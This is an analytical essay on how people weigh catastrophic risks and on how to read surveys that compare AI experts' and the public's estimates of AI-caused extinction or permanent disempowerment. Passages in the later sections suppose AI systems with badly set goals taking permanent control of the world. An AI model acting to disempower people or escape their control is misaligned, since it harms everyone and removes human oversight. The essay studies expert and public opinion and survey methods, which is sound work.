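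The wording of a question also affects how people choose between risks. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, respondents chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. One would certainly leave 400 dead, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described deaths, 78% took the gamble. When it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% took the certain option. Preferences that reverse with the wording are a poor guide to setting an exponent that gives extra weight to large numbers of deaths.

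The Underground and road studies avoid some of these problems because respondents were asked directly about accident size, and the results mostly count against giving large accidents extra weight. In a road-safety study by Rheinberger, the estimated exponent on the number of deaths was 0.84, which means that an accident that kills 100 people counts about as much as 48 accidents that each kill one. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death, while administrators were split. Laypeople there gave large accidents no more weight than the officials did, which is evidence against the idea that the public is generally more averse to catastrophe.

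Nuclear power may be an exception. Itaoka and others found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents, where respondents paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the probability. The evidence also comes mostly from accidents with fewer than 1,000 people at risk, so it may not apply to events that kill millions. For those, Sunstein took the opposite view to most respondents. He argued that the government should give a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths priority over the certainty of 200 deaths, although the expected toll is the same. He thought that losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

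People who give large accidents less weight may also be making an error. As a death toll rises, each additional death affects people less, which psychologists call "psychophysical numbing". If numbing explains the lower weight, a government has no more reason to adopt that weight than to adopt an exaggerated fear.

The question has affected spending on British railways. In 2003 the industry's safety board told operators they could stop spending three times as much to prevent deaths in major accidents, which cut the figure to £1.8 million per life saved, in later prices. According to *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents*, the engineering professor Philip Thomas objected that the advice relied on an index that combined the public's answers about multiple-death accidents into one number and was biased towards low values.

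### Slovic and Sunstein on dread

Paul Slovic, one of the Oregon researchers, argued that the public's idea of risk was "much richer than that of experts" and reflected legitimate concerns that experts leave out of their assessments. He thought that laypeople care whether a risk is dreaded, involuntary or unfairly shared, and that experts and the public therefore have "rival rationalities" and should respect each other's views. He wanted the public to have real power in decisions about risk.

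Reviewing a collection of Slovic's papers, Sunstein replied that the same data could reflect simple mistakes. People might fear a hazard because they think it kills many people, and then rate it badly on whatever characteristics the researchers list. He noted that smoking ranked 9th for risk and marijuana 85th in the 90-hazard study, and that voluntariness or fairness could hardly explain the difference. Respondents probably just thought smoking killed far more people.

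He also doubted that "dread" explained anything, since saying that people dread a risk may only be another way of saying that they fear it. Dread also depends partly on how likely the harm is. People don't dread attacks by unicorns, and they dread cancer partly because it is common.

Sunstein proposed testing whether laypeople's risk ratings follow their own mistaken estimates of deaths. The Oregon researchers had already found that ratings for nuclear power didn't follow laypeople's estimates of deaths in an average year, but his explanation could still be right if laypeople misjudge deaths from disasters.

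The stronger evidence he cited is research suggesting that people react to how bad and how vivid an outcome is, and hardly at all to how likely it is. Even a discussion made up mostly of trustworthy assurances that a danger is tiny can increase concern. If someone would be just as frightened by a one-in-a-million chance as by a one-in-a-thousand chance, that fear doesn't express a value that could be built into a risk measure, because the two chances must score differently on any sensible measure.

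Sunstein accepted part of Slovic's case. He called experts who consider only the number of lives "genuinely obtuse", and thought it reasonable to pay special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid, involve unusual suffering or mainly threaten children. He and Slovic disagreed more about how much of the public's fear comes from such values than about whether the values count.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic, Braman and Gastil, 2006) answered the book-length version of Sunstein's argument, published in 2005. It argued that people's views about how society should be organised influence which dangers they believe in. For example, people who favour equality and collective responsibility tend to worry about guns in private hands, while those who favour hierarchy or individual independence tend to worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. If Sunstein's experts overrode such fears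 as errors, they would also be overriding one side's vision of a good society, and the experts have such visions themselves.

This makes it harder to sort values from errors, but a belief shaped by values can still be false. A person who wants less regulation may conclude that a chemical is harmless, and a regulator can respect her politics and still test whether it causes cancer. Sunstein replied that cultural differences of this kind could themselves result from mental shortcuts and social influence. Kahan and his co-authors are most persuasive on who should decide, because an expert panel can't settle how much freedom people should give up for safety just by estimating deaths accurately.

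### Three ways to count dread

Fischhoff suggests counting worry as a harm, which means treating dread as a harm in itself. Suppose a million people live near a chemical plant and each would pay $20 a year to stop worrying about it. Their fear is then valued at $20 million a year. If expected deaths are 0.01 a year and the government values preventing a death at $8 million, the deaths add $80,000. Tripling the weight on each death would add another $160,000 and still leave out nearly all the harm. The fear should be counted separately, and the government may be able to reduce it by improving the plant or by giving people information they trust.

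People may also dread a particular way of dying. Sunstein suggested defining a dreaded risk as one that involves significant pain and suffering before death, and noted that people will pay more to prevent deaths from cancer than from heart disease. A higher weight per death makes sense for such risks, because each death involves that suffering. The weight need not be large. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) found that people's perceptions of hazards affected which safety programmes they preferred, but much less than the values used in public policy implied.

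Finally, dread may be evidence of how likely an accident is. Residents might fear a plant because they have smelled leaks that its owners never reported. An analyst should then investigate and, if they are right, raise her estimate of the probability of an accident. After that, their fear gives her no further reason to give deaths more weight. If she finds that the leaks were harmless steam, her estimate stays the same, but the residents' worry is still a harm until someone convinces them.

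### Recovery, learning and future generations

Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so the argument for giving irreversibility extra weight has to be about a loss beyond the deaths themselves. Survivors of an earthquake can rebuild the city and compensate the injured, but human extinction would leave nobody to do either.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) argued that nobody can learn about risks such as climate change by experiment, because the effects are irreversible on any timescale that matters. She thought standard expected-utility theories might work badly for such risks.

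An expected-value calculation can account for the value of learning, though, if it includes the option to wait. Suppose that a new technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 100 or a permanent loss of 80. Releasing it now has an expected value of 10. If a year of tests costing 5 would reveal which outcome to expect, waiting is worth $0.5\times100-5=45$. If people could instead undo the damage after release, leaving a loss of only 8, releasing it now would be worth 46, more than waiting. Irreversibility therefore changes the decision here without being given extra weight. Waiting is much less useful when the only way to discover the harm is to cause it, which is the situation Chichilnisky had in mind.

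The largest disagreement is about future generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the wars was much greater. His reason was that the Earth could remain habitable for at least a billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Killing everyone would prevent all the happiness that later people might have had, and any further progress in science, the arts and justice.

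Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that 100 trillion more would live in the future. One war would kill 7.92 billion people, and a second, worse war would kill those people and the remaining 80 million. Counting only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. If we also count future lives, and the survivors of the first war have a 90% chance of recovering, the first war would prevent about 10 trillion expected future lives and the second would prevent about 90 trillion more, so the difference between the two wars becomes the larger one. This reversal depends on the survivors' chance of recovering. If it were only 40%, the difference between peace and the first war would be larger again, because the first war would probably end civilisation too.

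In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of Parfit's comparison in a set of studies with 2,507 British and American participants. Their lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people, instead of the 99% in Parfit's. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter of the British sample thought the difference between extinction and the lesser catastrophe was greater than the difference between the lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe. The researchers described those who did as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

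More than 40% gave that answer when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The share also rose when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and became a clear majority when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and give little thought to the future that would be lost.

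The basic answers are therefore weak evidence that people have considered future generations and decided they don't matter. The higher figures don't prove that Parfit was right, because a prompt can bring a neglected consideration to mind but can also suggest which answer the researchers want. The promise of a very good future differs from such a prompt because it changes the facts of the case, and people who care about future lives ought to respond to that change.

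With the numbers above, counting future people raises the yearly score of hazard B, the invented extinction threat, from 80,000 expected deaths to about a billion expected lives lost. This increase doesn't require changing the probability or adding an exponent. Someone may reject the larger figure because they don't count never being born as a harm, or because they think no one has the evidence to predict a population so far ahead.

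### Counting the same harm twice

Extra weights can multiply quickly. Suppose an analyst raises the number of deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000. She doubles this because people dread the hazard, and doubles it again because its effects are irreversible, to reach 16,000. But people may dread the hazard because it could kill so many at once, and the irreversible effects may be the deaths. If so, she has weighted one feature of the accident three times.

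Double counting is more likely if she starts from a lay risk rating. Respondents may already have raised that rating for severity, catastrophic potential or a threat to future generations, all of which were part of the Oregon group's dread factor. Multiplying the rating by a "dread" score would then count them again.

According to Rheinberger and Treich, the American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. Posner deliberately used a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, so adding a separate allowance for horror would count it twice. Adding an allowance for later generations would not be double counting, because his figure covers only the people alive in 2100.

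A cost-benefit analysis can also count benefits twice. Sunstein described experiments in which people judged a technology's risks to be lower after learning that it had large benefits. If a government used those lower risk ratings and added the benefits separately, the benefits would both reduce the estimated risk and be counted on their own.

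## Reading surveys that compare AI experts with the public

Experts are far less worried than the public in some surveys about artificial intelligence (AI), but in others they give serious harm a higher probability than the public does. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in what the researchers asked and who they counted as an expert.

### Concern, harm and benefit

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The table gives some of the results from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

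| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will harm me personally | 43% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
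| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The first four rows come from questions that set benefits against harms. An expert who expects AI to cure diseases, but also thinks it could kill everyone, might truthfully say she is more excited than concerned. The last four rows are each about a single harm. The gap between experts and the public is large for jobs, smaller for human connection and roughly zero for the other two. So Pew's experts were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but they didn't see less harm in every area. None of these questions mentioned deaths or a catastrophe, so we can't tell from the answers how likely either group thought those were.

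Pew defined experts broadly. It drew up a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences, on subjects that included business, policy and ethics as well as research and development. McClain and colleagues warned that the results represent only the experts who responded. The definition also matters because experts in different sectors disagreed. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

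Men were more positive than women about AI's effect on the country, both among the experts (63% against 36%) and among the public (22% against 12%). With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive instead of 56%. The higher proportion of men among the experts therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 39 points between the groups.

### Ratings of AI scenarios

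A German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), is closer in design to the Oregon surveys. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI will do or be like in ten years. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

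In this survey, "risk" meant risk "for yourself personally". The researchers also asked about harm to society but left those answers out of the analysis because they closely followed the answers about personal risk. On average, the experts rated the scenarios as less risky than the public did (19 against 35), more useful (15 against −5) and more likely to happen (25 against 13). On a scale from negative to positive, the experts' average overall rating was −4 and the public's was −20.

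Brauner and colleagues then used regression to predict each group's overall verdict, $V$, from its ratings of risk, $R$, and benefit, $B$:

$$\text{experts: } V=-10.1-0.195R+0.623B$$

$$\text{public: } V=-3.6-0.361R+0.703B$$

Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for the experts and about twice as much for the public. The researchers treated this as a second difference between the groups, in addition to their different ratings. Swapping the two groups' formulas, as in the earlier example of practitioners and the public, shows that the different weights don't help explain why the public was more negative.

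| | Public's formula | Experts' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Public's ratings of risk and benefit | −19.8 | −20.1 |
| Experts' ratings of risk and benefit | 0.2 | −4.3 |

Applying either group's formula to the public's ratings gives almost the same overall judgment. The experts' formula gives risk less weight but also starts from a lower value, and these differences roughly cancel out. The gap between the groups therefore comes from their different ratings of risk and benefit. Those ratings are still ambiguous because they depend both on what respondents believe about AI and on what they mean by "risk" and "benefit".

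The statement that AI "destroys humanity" shows how ambiguous the risk ratings are. Experts gave it an average personal risk of 31, well below the 74 they gave AI that "knows everything about me". If they were rating how bad each outcome would be, this makes no sense, because the destruction of humanity would kill them. They may have rated it lower because they thought it very unlikely (its average likelihood was −76), but an expert who did this consistently should have rated the risk near −100. The average would be close to 31 if about two thirds of the experts gave the highest possible rating and a third gave the lowest, so they may have read the question in different ways.

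The public gave the same statement a risk of 42 and a likelihood of −20. Only about 25 experts would have rated any one statement, so the 11-point gap in risk could easily be chance, but the 56-point gap in likelihood is much too large for that. There is good evidence that experts and the public disagree about how likely this scenario is, but almost none that they rate its risk differently.

The sample has problems common to these surveys. More than half of the experts described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, rather than as experts. About 78% of the expert group were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51. The experts answered in English and the public in German, which is a drawback because the study is about what people mean by a word.

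### What AI researchers say about extinction

Asking for a probability removes some of this ambiguity. The best-known questions of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake.

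The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania noted that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. He concluded that the field couldn't agree on anything.

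These figures include disempowerment, which could leave people alive, but they are often reported as the chance that AI will kill everyone. Someone could answer 50% because they think AI systems may take permanent control of the world without killing anyone, and still put the chance of extinction at zero. The main question also has no time limit. AI Impacts asks two narrower versions, one about people's inability to control AI and one limited to the next 100 years.

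Wording had a moderate effect in the previous (2023) round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) called it the largest survey of its kind. In the paper's peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

The median on the main question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this may not reflect a large change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers differ. In the 2024 answers to all three versions combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If 2% of them had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have been below 10%.

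The low response rate is a bigger worry, because researchers who are anxious about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. In the most extreme case, where no nonrespondent would have given 10% or more, the true share would be about 5% instead of 51%. That is very unlikely, but we can't tell from the survey where the true share lies between those figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objection that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the survey has a worse reputation than it deserves because people misunderstand its method.

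The same researchers rated their concern about various scenarios over the next 30 years. Portfolio reported that 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. These results don't contradict the probabilities, because researchers evidently don't rank their concerns by expected deaths. A researcher can think false information is almost certain and extinction has a 10% chance, and still worry more about false information.

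Views about the speed of development don't measure risk either. In December 2024, 34% of the researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Researchers may have become more worried between the two surveys, but the questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

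Similar percentages in these surveys and in opinion polls can count people who gave quite different answers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 US adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. That is close to the 51% of researchers who gave a chance of at least 10%, but a researcher who thinks the chance is 10% would probably tell YouGov that it was unlikely.

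### Developers, safety specialists and forecasters

AI Impacts' respondents are mostly people who publish research. AI Impacts thought its sample probably under-represented the frontier companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where it found respondents.

We have mostly individual statements from frontier developers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians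 obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These people know the technology well, but they chose to speak, and a colleague who thinks the chance is 0.1% has less reason to post about it. Coxon could be right about what his colleagues believe, but it would take a survey of them to find out.

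AI safety specialists are a separate group with their own selection problem, since they may well have entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Before a 2026 summit on threats to humanity's survival, 59 attendees, many of them leading figures in AI safety, agreed to share their estimates of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. The median was 25%.

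Forecasters are a fourth group. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

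*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public's median answer was 35%, lower than the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%.

One reason may be that the public expects less from AI altogether. Portfolio reported that the public predicted slower progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. Someone who thinks AI will remain a modest office tool has little reason to expect it to cause a disaster. This can't be the full explanation, since the German public also expected less of AI in general than the experts did, but thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity. People may find that outcome easier to picture than an AI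 error that shuts down a power grid.

A likely event can add little to expected deaths. If the event killed exactly 50 people, a 62% chance of it over about 25 years would add just over one expected death a year. The institute also asked about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's summary doesn't give the public's answer to this question.

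The table compares the probabilities for the largest disasters. The last three rows come from a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which the public sample was 912 college graduates.

| Group | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
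| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Public, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% |

In 2022, the public's answer was close to the AI experts', while superforecasters, whom people might also call experts, gave a probability about eight times lower than the AI experts did.

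Most of the rows can't be compared directly because they cover different events. Even the word "catastrophic" can mean many things. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts a severity scale on which a catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, economic collapse or a total surveillance state. Those experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five kinds of AI risk, including inequality and unemployment, even with some safeguards in place. You can't turn such an answer into expected deaths without knowing which catastrophe the expert had in mind.

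### Percentages and odds

The 2022 tournament also produced the most worrying result about answer format. When the public sample answered in percentages, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked them to answer as odds, in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were roughly a million times lower, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

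That is a far larger shift than question format produced for influenza deaths, probably because people have no experience of extinction to check their answers against. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but is asked for a percentage may write 1% because it seems like the smallest ordinary answer. Someone who has just read about events with tiny probabilities may instead give odds of one in millions. The percentage format could have raised the first set of answers, and the examples could have lowered the second, so neither set clearly shows what people believe.

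We don't know how much experts' answers would change in the same test. Until someone runs it with experts, we can't tell how much of any difference between experts who gave percentages and laypeople who gave odds is due to the response format.

### From a century to a year

Once a question specifies the event, the period and the format, its answers can be compared with other hazards. If the probability of an event over $n$ years is $P$, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is

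$$p=1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

For a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, starting from 2026, $n$ is 74 years and the annual probability $p$ is about 0.07%. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, that is about 5.5 million expected deaths per year. The table shows the same calculation for some other answers, assuming that everyone dies.

| Answer | Years | Yearly probability | Expected annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
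| 10% within a decade | 10 | 1% | 84 million |
| 5% by 2100 | 74 | 0.07% | 5.5 million |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 78 | 0.005% | 390,000 |
| 1 in 20 million by 2100 (public, 2022, any cause) | 78 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 5 |

Spreading the risk evenly across years is a simplification. Many researchers expect the danger to be greatest around the time when AI systems first surpass people, so the risk in a given year could be far above or below the average.

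Still, the numbers are so large that the choice between definitions of risk hardly matters. Measured by expected deaths, Hazard A, which killed 50,000 people a year, would rank below AI for anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2100 above about 1 in 2,200. A researcher could answer 10% to AI Impacts' question and think that only 1% of the bad outcomes would kill everyone and the rest would kill no one. Her estimate of the chance of extinction would still be 1 in 1,000, which is above that threshold if the danger falls before 2100. She would then rank AI among the largest risks on expected deaths alone, without giving extra weight to catastrophe or dread.

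The experts' answers about a smaller disaster support the same conclusion. If AI progresses slowly, their 2% chance of an event that kills at least 10% of people implies more than 200,000 expected deaths a year. With rapid progress, the figure is above a million.

The traditional explanation, that experts count only deaths, is not enough to explain why an AI expert gives AI a low risk rating. She may think the probability of disaster is very low. She may be going by recorded deaths, which for an AI extinction are zero. Or she may have understood the question differently, as about today's systems, her own safety or the balance of harms and benefits. For example, Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported that Hubinger considers the risk from currently available models low, although he gives extinction within a decade a chance of more than 10%. He could answer "low" on a survey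 about present AI and "high" on one about future AI without changing his mind.

### Whether an AI disaster is a low-probability event

Writers on risk often use "low-probability, high-consequence" for the kind of accident that the public fears and experts discount. The phrase suited the worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study, which had odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any given year. A 5% chance of disaster by 2100 is about 1,400 times as high per year, and Hubinger's figure is more than 20,000 times as high. People who answer 5% think a disaster is less likely than not, but they would not call it a low-probability event in the reactor engineers' sense.

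In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the chance at 60–80%. Some other respondents called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and others thought that nobody knew enough to give a number.

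The probability is therefore part of what people disagree about. An analyst who calls an AI disaster a "low-probability catastrophe" assumes that the probability is low, and a researcher who puts the phrase in a survey question tells respondents to assume it too. The label can also make people seem to mean different things by "risk" when they actually disagree about the probability. If everyone agreed that the probability was tiny, only an unusual weight on catastrophe could explain a high risk rating. But a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more, so a high rating can reflect a belief that the probability is high.

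### The comparison nobody has made

No published survey appears to have asked developers at frontier companies and members of the public the same questions about how risky AI is, how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill. Pew compared attitudes. Brauner and colleagues asked both groups about risk and likelihood, but their experts were academics and their likelihood scale had no probabilities. LEAP's question about harm by 2050 comes closest, but its experts come from several professions, and respondents gave a probability but no risk rating.

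A survey of this kind could use the four questions described earlier for practitioners and the public, with a few changes for AI. It would ask separately about extinction and disempowerment, and separately about present and future systems. Half of each group would answer in percentages and half in odds, so that researchers could see how much the format affected each group's answers. Sampling would be the hard part, because frontier companies employ relatively few people and some of them may not feel free to answer. The researchers would need to guarantee anonymity and report how many people at each company declined to take part.
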